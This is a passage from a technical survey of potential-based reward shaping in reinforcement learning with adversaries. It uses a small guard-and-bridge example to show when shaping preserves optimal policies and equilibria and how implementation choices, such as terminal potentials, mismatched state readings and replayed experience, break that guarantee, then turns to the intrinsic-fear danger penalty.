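A potential that ignores the guard avoids this problem. An agent that can't see him may still be unable to carry out the best policy, but that is true with or without shaping. Shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so it also preserves the order of the policies the agent can carry out.

The designer must also compute F from the state the agent actually reached, which may differ from the one it was trying to reach. Suppose the agent earned the shaping reward for arriving at G every time it tried to leave B, even when it was blocked. With Φ(B) = −0.1 and p = 0.8, it would collect 0.1 per attempt and need five attempts on average. The bridge route would then seem to be worth 0.874, more than the detour's true value of 0.810, although the bridge route's true value is 0.643. An adversary who tampers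 with the agent's perception can cause this kind of error even when the formula is right.

Averaging can introduce the same error less visibly. Grand-Clément shows that in an ordinary Markov decision process, replacing a reward that depends on the next state with its average for each action does not change the optimal policies. But the average depends on the transition probabilities. In B, with Φ(B) = −0.04, the average shaping reward per attempt is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0256 at p = 0.4, and 0.0112 at p = 0.8. If the designer fixes it at 0.0256, the shaping reward for attempting the bridge is too large once the guard blocks more often.

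*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that a program that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour can't distinguish the true reward from shaped versions of it. A shaped reward recovered under one set of transition rules can have a different optimal policy from the true reward under another. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, which assumes that the shaping reward depends on the state reached under the new rules.

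### Games with several players

The worst-case guard wants only to harm the agent, and he chooses after the agent has committed to a policy. A stochastic game is more general, because each player has its own reward and the players' joint actions determine what happens next. How good a policy is depends on what the other players do, so one looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only its own.

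Two proofs extend the 1999 theorem to such games. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, add up the rewards along a path and show that shaping changes player i's return by −Φᵢ(s₀), whatever the players do. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no player can get a higher return by changing only their own policy. Shaping changes a player's return by the same amount under every policy, so it neither creates nor removes equilibria.

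Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering each state separately. For every combination of actions the players could take in a state, they consider the value to player i if all players follow the equilibrium afterwards. Shaping lowers each of these values by Φᵢ(s), so the players face the same game in each state as before, with a constant subtracted from each player's payoffs. The algebra is the same as in the single-agent proof, except that an average over all players' equilibrium actions replaces the maximum.

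Each player can have its own potential or none, which is useful when the designer trains only the agent. If the guard's reward is the negative of the agent's, the game is zero-sum. When only the agent receives shaping rewards, the two players' rewards no longer sum to zero at each step, but the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original.

A designer might also train a simulated guard on the negative of the agent's shaped reward. Finding the guard's most harmful response to a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* points out for its own adversary. The simulated guard's reward includes −F, which is potential-based shaping with potential −Φ, so the shaping doesn't change his most harmful response either.

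Garrido-Merchán stresses that each potential must depend only on the state, not on the other players' actions. Bonuses that reward one player for another's success don't qualify. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Giving each player the sum of the two rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, which may be a good engineering decision but creates a different game.

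Lu and colleagues also prove the converse, which Devlin and Kudenko do not: for any extra reward that isn't potential-based, there is a game whose equilibria it changes. Their proof uses the three-state construction described earlier, in which only the first player's action affects which state comes next. This rules out a guarantee that such rewards preserve equilibria in all games, but it shows little about their effects when the opponent's choices matter.

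### A guard who picks a route in secret

The map provides a small game of that kind. As the agent leaves S, the guard secretly picks one of the two routes, and he then blocks its last step with probability 0.8. After the first step, his position is part of the state, but by then the agent has no choices left. The agent's expected returns are:

| | Guard on the bridge | Guard on the detour |
|---|---|---|
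| Agent takes the bridge | 0.643 | 0.900 |
| Agent takes the detour | 0.810 | 0.579 |

Only the value of the guarded detour is new. When the detour is guarded, L2 is worth 0.2/0.28 = 0.714, and the two steps leading there reduce this to 0.579.

If the agent always took the same route, the guard would wait for it there. The agent does better to choose at random, with odds that make the guard's choice irrelevant. If it takes the bridge with probability x, that means

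0.643x + 0.810(1 − x) = 0.900x + 0.579(1 − x)

The solution is x = 9/19, which gives an expected return of 0.731 wherever the guard stands. With a fixed route, the agent could guarantee at most 0.643. The guard must also randomize, and in equilibrium he stands on the bridge with probability 25/38.

If the agent receives shaping rewards based on the bad potential, which is 0.5 at S, every entry in the table falls by 0.5. The bridge row becomes 0.143 and 0.400, and the detour row becomes 0.310 and 0.079. Since x depends only on the differences between entries, the agent still takes the bridge 9 times in 19. Its return with shaping is 0.231, and its task return is still 0.731.

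A non-potential-based bonus of 0.2 for stepping onto the bridge does much worse. It raises the bridge row to 0.843 and 1.100, so the bridge now looks better than the detour wherever the guard stands. The agent always takes the bridge, and because the agent is predictable, the guard always waits there and the task return falls to 0.643.

If the guard could see which way the agent went before choosing his post, randomising would no longer help, and the agent could do no better than 0.643. Grand-Clément relates both situations to robust Markov decision processes. When the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, he in effect moves after seeing the agent's action, and some deterministic policy is optimal. When he can choose separately for each state but not for each action, the two players in effect move at once, and the agent may have to randomise. The shift of −Φ(S) is the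 same in both models.

### Which equilibrium the players learn

When a game has several equilibria, shaping preserves the whole set, but players who learn with shaping may reach a different equilibrium from players who learn without it. Devlin and Kudenko show that Wiewiora's equivalence still holds when several agents learn at once, so shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the starting values in an agent's table. They point to earlier work in which the outcome depended strongly on the learners' initial beliefs. If a single agent is sure to find an optimal policy eventually, the order in which it explores affects only how long that takes. With several learners, one agent's exploration changes what the others experience, and they adapt to it.

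In a zero-sum game, such a change does not reduce the agent's expected return against a perfect opponent. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) notes that a two-player zero-sum game of this kind always has an equilibrium and that its value is unique. Any equilibrium policy guarantees the agent at least this value, and a perfect opponent never allows it more, so the agent can use any of them.

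When the adversary doesn't choose the worst case, some worst-case optimal policies have higher expected returns than others. In an example from Abate and colleagues, an agent tries to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. Once there, it has a 0.5 probability of falling back at each step. The first of its two actions reaches the state with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where the adversary sets ξ anywhere from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0, neither action can reach the state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is worst-case optimal. At any other ξ, the second action is better. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, always using the second action gives an expected return of 4.5, compared with about 2.9 for always using the first.

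Abate and colleagues would break such ties by choosing a best-effort policy. A policy is not best-effort if some other policy does at least as well under all permitted transition probabilities and better under some. Potential-based shaping preserves the best-effort policies too, because it shifts the returns of all policies equally under any given transition probabilities. But training only against the worst case does not steer an agent towards a best-effort policy. In the example, the agent's starting values or its potential could decide which of the tied policies it learns.

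Outside zero-sum games, different equilibria can have different values. Two players may coordinate on an outcome that is good for both or settle for a safe one with lower rewards. In an experiment by Devlin and Kudenko, the choice of potential determined which outcome the players reached. Much interference comes from someone whose interests partly match the agent's. For example, a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car also wants to arrive, so an equilibrium with few interruptions may be better for both than one with many. Policy invariance doesn't ensure that a shaped agent will learn the better equilibrium.

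### Adversaries who can close every route

Suppose the guards can close both routes for good. With discounting, every policy then has a worst-case return of 0 without shaping and −Φ(S) with it. All policies are therefore worst-case optimal in both versions of the task, including one that leads the agent onto the bridge and leaves it stuck there. Policy invariance holds, but it is useless because the worst-case return no longer distinguishes between policies.

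*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* shows that this happens whenever the set of permitted attacks is large enough. The worst-case value of every action in every state is then the same minimum. The paper therefore limits the adversary by how much damage he does. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, the best policy against it can still achieve at least

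worst-case value + α × (undisturbed value − worst-case value)

When α = 0, the adversary may do anything the original set permits, and when α = 1, he may not lower any value. On the map, where the worst-case values are 0, α = 0.3 requires the guards to leave the bridge worth at least 0.27 and the detour at least 0.243. They can then block at most about 96% of attempts on each route. If they block as many as allowed, the bridge is again the better choice. The paper proves that, in general, if unrestricted attacks would destroy all reward, the worst attacks within the limit preserve the order of the undisturbed values.

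A limited adversary can still change the best route when some routes are more exposed than others. If a guard can close the bridge but can't reach the detour, the bridge is worth 0.9α under the limit. The detour is worth 0.81, so the agent prefers it whenever α is below 0.9. Under the paper's general rule, the agent switches when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in undisturbed value. The rule also has a correction term, which is zero here. On the map, the gain is 0.81 and the loss is 0.09, which gives the same threshold.

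Potential-based shaping does not change which attacks satisfy the limit. In any state s, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the undisturbed value, the worst-case value and the value under attack. The required minimum is a weighted average of the first two, so it falls by the same amount as the value under attack.

The paper illustrates the idea on a grid where the adversary alters the transition probabilities. An agent that planned against the full set of attacks became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while one that planned with α = 0.3 reached it. Both agents knew all the grid's rules.

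The paper's method for agents that have to learn trains a second neural network to predict how much return an attack of a given strength would leave, and uses it to find the strongest attack within the limit. The method was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. Agents trained with α = 0.6 did best across a wide range of attack strengths and outperformed agents trained against attacks of constant or random strength. The paper leaves learning experiments with altered transitions, such as a guard blocking the agent's moves, to future work.

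## Counterexamples: how the guarantee fails

All the proofs rely on the same cancellation. Shaping adds a state's potential to the agent's reward when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If the subtraction never happens, or the amount is different, some shaping reward stays in the return. An adversary can cause this, and so can a programming decision that looks harmless when there is no adversary.

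### Episodes that end before the agent pays

Suppose the guard captures the agent instead of blocking it. Each attempt to step from B to G succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the episode. The bridge is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the detour, worth 0.81, is better.

If the capture state now has a potential of 1, and S and G have a potential of 0, a captured agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 for arriving in the capture state. (The potential of B cancels, so it can be anything.) This happens on the agent's second step, so it adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the return, as much as a completed detour earns. The agent never leaves the capture state, so no later step subtracts the potential. With a 0.2 chance of capture, shaping raises the bridge's expected return by 0.162 to 0.882. An agent that maximises R + F therefore takes the bridge.

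No designer would choose that potential by hand, but a learned potential could easily take such a value. A neural network that scores states by how close they look to the goal might give a high score to a capture one step away from G. A potential that is too low causes the opposite error. If the guard captures the agent only 6% of the time, the bridge is worth 0.846 and is the better route. A capture potential of −1 lowers the bridge's apparent value to 0.797, so the agent takes the detour.

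Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traces the problem to the potential of the final state. After N steps the total shaping reward is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent's choices affect both N and the final state s_N. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two end states. One gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, and the other gives no reward and has potential 1000. With shaping, the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

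With discounting, the 1999 theorem avoids this because the agent in its model stays in the end state forever, and each step there earns a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ. For the capture state that is −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −1, which exactly cancels the agent's credit on arrival. A program that stops the episode on arrival leaves out these later negative rewards.

Grześ earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last step, but that only moves the problem back by one state. The bad potential from the earlier examples is 0.5 at S, 0.2 at B, 1 at L1 and L2, and 0 at G. If the step into G earns no shaping reward, the unguarded bridge returns 0.58 and the detour 1.12, because the potential of L2 is never subtracted. Keeping the formula and setting the potential of the final state to zero fixes this, because the shaping reward for the last step of the detour then subtracts the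 full potential of L2.

This rule applies to any state in which an episode stops, even if the agent has only run out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. A guard who blocks the agent until the time limit decides which state comes last, so the program has to apply the rule whenever an episode stops, not just at listed goal states. Grześ shows that, without discounting, the end states may also share any other constant potential C. With discounting, sharing a constant isn't enough, because the leftover γᴺC is larger for shorter routes when C is positive.

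The theorem for games needs the same condition. Grześ illustrates this with a two-step game in which the first player begins by choosing one of two branches. One branch gives both players 9, and the other gives them 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. No equilibrium of the original game ends at −10, because the first player could get 9 by switching branches. But if the state with reward −10 has a large enough potential when the game stops, an equilibrium of the shaped game ends there.

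### The same bonus for every step

Adding the same constant c to every reward can change the optimal policy, even though it seems to favour no state over another. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the constant is itself a shaping reward, with potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. The optimal policy can change because the end states have that potential too. Earlier work on constant shifts had overlooked this.

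With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 per step corresponds to a potential of −2 everywhere. On the unguarded map, the bridge now returns 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 1.28, and the detour returns 0.81 + 0.2 × 2.71 = 1.352. The agent takes the longer route because it collects one more bonus. Interference makes this worse, because if the guard closes the bridge for good, an agent that walks onto it and stays there collects 0.2 per step forever. The discounted total is 2, which is more than either route to the goal returns.

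Shifting the potential only in states where the episode continues fixes this. With −2 in those states and 0 at G, the step into G gives an extra reward of 2. The unguarded bridge returns 2.90 and the detour 2.81, which restores the original difference of 0.09. But a step into a capture state would also receive the extra 2. Although complete returns still rank the policies correctly, an agent that has seen only a few episodes may seek capture because of the large reward. Müller and Kudenko warn that this kind of shift can draw early exploration towards every end state, or away from all of them.

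Their later method, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, limits the potential instead. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, end states have potential 0, and all other potentials lie between 0 and 0.9. A step into the goal therefore earns at least 0.1 in total, while a step into any other end state earns at most 0. In a task where a guard can capture the agent, being caught in a promising state would immediately give the agent a negative reward.

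### Rewards for moves the agent didn't make

In the previous section, paying for every attempt to cross as if it had succeeded made the bridge look worth 0.874 instead of 0.643, with p = 0.8 and Φ(B) = −0.1. Every attempt earns a shaping reward of 0.1, so the apparent value of B satisfies

v = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9v

which gives v = 1.071. The step from S to B costs 0.09, and −0.09 + 0.9 × 1.071 = 0.874.

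A blocked attempt leaves the agent in B, so its shaping reward should be only 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 = 0.01. The agent receives 0.09 too much for each block. The expected discounted number of blocks from S is about 2.57, which accounts for the whole error of 0.231. An agent on the detour receives no excess reward. The negative potential was meant to discourage the agent from taking the bridge, but any potential below about −0.072 makes the agent take it. If the guard blocks every attempt, the bridge is worth 0 but appears to be worth 0.81, the same as the detour.

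A reward inferred from an expert's behaviour can hide the same mistake, because it may contain shaping that nobody put there deliberately. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learned reward that depends only on the state and the action:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

Here r is the true reward and T(s, a) is the state that followed during training. In the training environment this is ordinary potential-based shaping. If the same action later leads somewhere else, r̂ still contains the potential of the old destination, and the potentials no longer cancel. On the map, a reward learned before the guard arrived would credit the agent with reaching G every time it tried to leave B.

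The paper's remedy is to learn a reward that depends only on the current state. The paper proves that such a reward, if it reproduces the expert's behaviour, equals the true reward up to a constant and so works under any transition rules. The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the current state and that the training environment connects its states closely enough. The paper's converse claim, that a reward must be state-only to work under all transition rules, is too strong. By the 1999 theorem, a shaping reward computed from both the current state and the state the agent actually reaches also works under all rules.

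The experiments support the remedy. In one, an agent learned a reward in a maze where it had to go left around a wall. The experimenters then moved the wall so that only the route on the right was open. Agents trained on the state-only reward from the paper's method reached the goal consistently, while agents trained on rewards that also depended on the action went back to the old path, which was now blocked. In another experiment, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled. Retraining with the state-only reward produced a new way of crawling and an average score of 130, compared with −59 for reusing the policy learned on the intact robot. The learned reward was still far from perfect, since training on the true reward gave 316.

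*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) finds a further problem with this type of algorithm. The rewards it learns depend on the agent's policy during reward learning, as well as on the transition rules.

Two other papers try to supply the missing information about the transition rules. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) replaces the potential of the next state with its expected value under a model of the environment. This preserves the optimal policy if the model matches the agent's environment. A model trained before the guard appeared would predict that every attempt reaches G, and would reproduce the false value of 0.874. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from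 at least two experts, who acted under sufficiently different transition rules, carries over to any transition rules. With one expert, its guarantee covers only small changes. A reward learned from one expert on an open bridge and another on a guarded one would be more likely to carry over than a reward learned from the first expert alone.

The discount factor can cause a similar mismatch. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if data can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions under one discount factor, it can't guarantee the right optimal policies under another. Hand-written shaping can fail in the same way. Suppose the designer omits γ and uses Φ(s') − Φ(s), while the agent discounts by 0.9. With the bad potential, the return is 0.42 for the unguarded bridge and 0.50 for the detour, so the agent wrongly takes the detour.

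### False readings

An adversary who tampers with an agent's perception usually doesn't break shaping. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, defines its attack as one on a trained agent. By then the agent no longer receives shaping rewards, so the attack can't corrupt them by making the program compute potentials from false states.

When training includes the attack, a program could compute the potential from either the true state or the one reported to the agent. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) trains an agent against an imagined attacker to prepare it for a real one. In this paper, as in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the environment's transitions and rewards still depend on the true state, so the simulator has both states at every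 step.

Write xₜ for the number that the program uses as the potential at time t, whichever record it comes from. If the program uses this number both for arriving and for leaving, the shaping reward for the step is γxₜ₊₁ − xₜ, and after N steps the total is

γᴺx_N − x₀

The intermediate terms cancel even if every reading was false, but two conditions remain. The last number, x_N, must be zero, so the program should set it to zero when the episode ends, whatever the final reading shows. The first number, x₀, must be the same for every policy. An adversary who knows the agent's policy before the start could violate this second condition. With the bad potential, he might report S truthfully when the agent follows one policy and as L1 when it follows another. The returns would then shift by −0.5 and −1, and this difference of 0.5 is much larger than the 0.09 between the two routes. Using a fixed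 number for x₀ prevents this.

The guarantee can fail when the program uses different readings of the state for arrivals and departures. Suppose it uses the true state for arrivals and the reported state for departures, and the adversary makes L1 look like B. On the unguarded map, with the bad potential, an agent on the detour receives 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.40 for reaching L1. When it moves on to L2, the program subtracts the potential of B instead of L1, so the shaping reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.70 instead of −0.10. The detour now returns 1.03, compared with 0.40 for the bridge.

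If the program had used the false reading both times, the first step would have earned −0.32 and the second 0.70. The detour would have returned 0.31, the same as with honest readings. The error does harm here because the program corrects it in only one of the two places.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* avoids the mixture in its learning updates. The agent chooses actions from the attacked reading, but the program computes each update from the true states before and after the step. The paper describes this as a modelling choice about what training may use. Shaping rewards computed from those two true states would cancel in the usual way. A robot training outside a simulator has no record of its true state, so it would have to store each reading and use it twice.

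Many studies limit the attack to readings within a distance ε of the true state, which also limits the damage from mixed readings. If the potential changes by at most K per unit of distance, each mismatch is at most Kε. With γ = 0.9, the mismatches can change a policy's return by at most 9Kε, and the difference between two policies' returns by at most 18Kε. A smooth potential therefore offers some protection, but one that jumps between neighbouring states, as on the map, offers very little.

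### Advice that becomes a reward

The time-varying theorem allows a learner to revise its potential during training, which suggests a way to use any advice without changing which policies are optimal. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed such a method, dynamic potential-based advice, in 2015. A human or artificial adviser rewards whichever actions it likes, and the learner finds a potential that turns this advice into potential-based shaping. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a flaw in the method's proof.

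The method gives a potential to each pair of state and action. Alongside its ordinary values, the agent learns a second set of values, Φ, for which the reward is minus the advice. The shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s', a') − Φₜ(s, a)

where a' is the agent's next action. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies its own Bellman equation, so on average Φ(s, a) equals minus the advice plus γΦ(s', a'). Rearranged, this means that F equals the advice. The agent therefore ends up with the adviser's raw bonus added to its reward, which is what potential-based shaping was supposed to prevent.

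Behboudian and colleagues show that shaping lowers each action value at time t by the current potential, Φₜ(s, a). The original proof used the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), which is correct only for the agent's first action. Under that formula, starting Φ at zero removes the shift, so the agent can pick the action with the highest shaped value. The error would change no decision if the potential depended on the state alone, but here the shift differs between actions and can change which one the agent picks.

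On the map, suppose an adviser gives the bonus that misled the agent earlier, 0.2 for stepping onto the bridge with the guard at p = 0.8. The potential of that action settles at −0.2, and every other potential stays at 0. The agent again values the bridge at 0.843 and takes it. If the agent adds the current potential back before choosing, the bridge's value drops to 0.643 and the agent takes the detour.

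Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid, with an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents that used the original method failed to settle on the shortest path, and more exploration at the start didn't help. Earlier tests had used only good advice, so the failure had gone unnoticed. Agents that added back the current potential found the shortest path.

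With this correction, agents given good advice learned more slowly than agents given none. Good advice keeps lowering the potential of the recommended actions. The agent adds back the latest potential, which is lower than the ones that shaped its earlier rewards, so it undervalues the actions the adviser recommends.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns its ordinary values from the task reward and uses the advice only to choose actions. It picks the action with the highest value of

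Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 in equal steps, one after each episode. Once ξ reaches zero, the advice no longer affects behaviour, and the agent is an ordinary learner that can still converge if it keeps exploring. On the small grid, it found the shortest path even with the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and in a task where it had to balance a pole on a moving cart. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) accepts both the flaw and the repair.

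The speed of the fade matters. On the small grid, the experimenters chose the best setting for each adviser, fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who suspects that an adversary is giving the advice wouldn't know in advance which setting to use. With a slow fade, the agent would still reach the right policy eventually, but it would follow harmful advice for longer.

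### Old experience and new potentials

Many agents store their past steps and train on them repeatedly. If the potential has changed since a step was stored, the programmer must choose which version to use for that step. Bahrpeyma distinguishes three ways of doing this.

One way to break the guarantee is to update the potential of the state the agent reached but keep the old potential for the state it left, so that the potentials no longer cancel. Suppose the learner raises the bad potential of L1 and L2 from 1 to 1.1 after the agent has walked both routes on the unguarded map. If the program uses the new potential for arrivals and the old one for departures, the detour's return rises from 0.31 to 0.481, above the bridge's 0.40.

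Another option is to recompute both terms with the current potential. The detour's return is then 0.31 again, and the 1999 theorem applies as if the potential had never changed. But when the potential is next revised, the agent has to learn different action values, even though the optimal policies stay the same.

The program can also store both original potentials with each step. This preserves the cancellation along the path the agent took, as the time-varying theorem requires. However, a training batch mixes steps from different times. Suppose the potential of S was 0.5 when the agent tried the bridge and 0.3 when it tried the detour, and all other potentials stayed the same. The stored rewards then give estimates of 0.40 for the bridge and 0.51 for the detour. Each estimate is correct for the potential in use when the agent tried that route, but the comparison between them is wrong until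 the agent collects newer steps for the bridge.

Bahrpeyma concludes that no storage rule gives a valid cancellation, a faithful record and a stable learning target without a drawback. One compromise is to revise the potential only at long intervals and discard the stored steps each time, which wastes data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares the options.

The uncertainty affects current methods. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, which relies on the time-varying theorem, recomputes its stored shaping rewards after every update of the potential. Bahrpeyma objects that it is unclear from the description whether the method recomputes one term or both. The paper's formula uses the same potential for both states, which suggests that the method recomputes both. If so, the fixed-potential theorem, not the time-varying one, covers each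 version of the task.

### Potentials computed from the learner itself

Some potentials depend on the agent's own value estimates, its current policy or its stored experience. Bahrpeyma argues that one can then state policy invariance only for an enlarged process whose state includes these quantities, and that this doesn't imply invariance in the original task. A potential that depends only on the time, or on a simple record such as visit counts, requires adding much less to the state.

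This is consistent with the cancellation, which holds on every path no matter why the potential was revised. Within one episode, the potential of S is already fixed when the agent starts, so it shifts the return of every policy equally. Across separate training runs, each agent's policy has influenced its own potential, so the shift can differ between agents.

Suppose two agents on the unguarded map each use their own value estimates as the potential. One always takes the bridge, so its potential at S settles at 0.90. The other always takes the detour, so its potential at S settles at 0.81. Their shaped returns are 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 and 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, so a designer who compared them by shaped return would see a tie, although the first is better. Comparing finished agents by the task reward alone avoids this problem.

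Such an agent also trains its value estimates on a reward that depends partly on those estimates. Bahrpeyma notes that theorists have analysed this loop for agents that store values in tables, but that the results don't cover neural networks trained on replayed data.

### What remains after the cancellation

A single formula covers the changes to individual returns. Let Aₜ be the potential that the program credits when the agent arrives at time t, and Dₜ the potential that it subtracts when the agent leaves. Over an episode of N steps, the total shaping reward is

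−D₀ + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ − Dₜ) + γᴺA_N

where the sum runs from t = 1 to N − 1. Policy invariance holds if this total has the same expected value for every policy. The simplest way to ensure this is to make Aₜ equal Dₜ at every step between, set A_N to zero and fix D₀ in advance. In each failure on the map, the total contains a leftover that differs between the two routes:

| Failure | Task return, bridge / detour | Leftover, bridge / detour |
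|---|---|---|
| Capture state has potential 1 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.162 / 0 |
| Bonus of 0.2 for every step | 0.90 / 0.81 | −1.62 / −1.458 |
| Shaping for the intended move | 0.643 / 0.81 | 0.231 / 0 |
| Formula leaves out γ | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.02 / 0.19 |
| L1 looks like B on departure only | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0 / 0.72 |
| Advice to take the bridge | 0.643 / 0.81 | 0.20 / 0 |
| Only arrivals use the new potential | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0 / 0.171 |

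In the first two rows, the leftover comes from A_N. In the row on advice, it comes from D₀, because the starting potential depends on the agent's first action. In the other rows, it comes from differences between Aₜ and Dₜ at intermediate steps. D₀ also causes the comparison between training runs to fail, since each agent's policy has helped to set its own starting potential.

A leftover that depends on the policy changes the best route only if it favours the worse route by more than that route's disadvantage in task return, as it does in every row of the table. With a capture potential of 0.5 instead of 1, the leftover on the bridge would be 0.081. The detour's task return is higher by 0.09, so the agent would still choose the detour, but only by 0.009.

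## Bounds and experiments on learned danger estimates

A learned danger estimate can be used as a potential, in which case the rules already described apply. Many methods instead subtract it from the reward as a plain penalty. This can change the optimal policy, but there is a bound on how much task reward the agent can lose. The bound is useful when the best route avoids danger, but an adversary can put danger on that route.

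### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016, revised 2018) introduced the penalty under the name "intrinsic fear" to stop agents from forgetting their accidents. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a Q-learner that stores its values in a neural network instead of a table. Once it has learned to avoid accidents, its new experience contains hardly any, so further training overwrites what the network had learned about them and the agent gradually starts repeating them. A table doesn't have this problem, because an entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that state again.

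The designer supplies a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened. After each catastrophe, the program adds the last few states before it to a list of danger states, and the earlier states of the episode to a list of safe ones. The number of steps it counts back is called the fear radius. A second neural network, the classifier, learns to distinguish danger states from safe ones. Half of its training examples come from the danger list, labelled 1, and half from the safe list, labelled 0. Its output F(s), between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that s will lead to a catastrophe within the fear radius.

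The even split inflates this estimate when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a guard captures the agent on 20 of 100 trips over the bridge, and the fear radius is one step. The danger list then contains B 20 times. If the program counts successful crossings as safe, the safe list contains S 100 times and B 80 times. B makes up all of the dangerous half of the training examples and 80/180 of the safe half, so a perfectly trained classifier would estimate B's danger as 1/(1 + 80/180) = 0.69, although the true risk of capture is 0.2.

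The Q-learner then subtracts the estimate for the next state from its learning target:

target = r + maxₐ′ Q(s', a') − λF(s')

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty, and the program raises it gradually from zero. The program subtracts λF(s') from the reward when the agent enters state s' and adds nothing back when the agent leaves, so each pass through a danger state lowers the agent's return. The penalty is therefore not potential-based shaping, and by the converse of the 1999 theorem, there are tasks in which it changes the optimal policy.

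### A bound on the loss

The 2016 version of the paper avoided the problem by defining catastrophes as states that an optimal policy never comes near. If the classifier gives zero to every state outside the danger zone, the penalty leaves the optimal policy's return unchanged and can only lower the returns of other policies, so the optimal policy stays optimal.

The revised version allows an optimal policy to spend up to a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. The policy that is best under the penalised reward then loses at most λε in task reward per step.

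To prove this, let J(π) be the average task reward per step under policy π, and let d(π) be the average value of F. The penalised score of π is J(π) − λd(π). Let π* be optimal for the task and π̃ optimal for the penalised task.

1. F is at most 1 in the danger zone and 0 elsewhere, so d(π*) is at most ε. The penalised score of π* is therefore at least J(π*) − λε.
2. No policy has a higher penalised score than π̃, so J(π̃) − λd(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε.
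3. The penalty never raises a score, so J(π̃) ≥ J(π̃) − λd(π̃). Together with step 2, this gives J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε.

The last step throws away the term λd(π̃). Keeping it gives a sharper result:

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ λ[ d(π*) − d(π̃) ]

The agent gives up task reward only in exchange for less danger, and λ is the highest price it will pay.

A second theorem in the revised paper bounds the average loss in penalised return caused by the classifier's mistakes, when the classifier is the best fit to N training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, this loss is at most of the order of λ(C + log(1/δ))/N, where C measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The bound shrinks with more data and grows with λ. (A further term appears if the agent plans with a smaller discount factor than the task's.) Bounds of this type assume that the training examples resemble the states where the agent will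 use the classifier, which may not hold if the adversary changes its behaviour after training.

The three-step proof works for any F between 0 and 1, so it also covers a bad classifier. The loss in task reward is at most λ times the average *predicted* danger along an optimal policy's path. False alarms on that path can therefore reduce task reward. If the classifier misses real danger, the bound doesn't get worse, but the agent loses the protection the penalty was meant to give.

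### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues designed their first test, Adventure Seeker, to expose the forgetting. A player on a slope moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step, with random noise of about the same size. The reward is the player's position, from 0 at the bottom of the slope to 1 at the top. A player who passes either end falls off, and the episode ends. The optimal policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN soon learned something close to this, but then kept switching between it and always going right, and its rate of falls never declined. With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs.

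The bound explains little of this success. Rewards in Adventure Seeker lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 per step. With λ = 40, the bound reaches 1 once the optimal policy spends 2.5% of its time in the danger zone, and that policy keeps the player as close to the upper edge as is safe.

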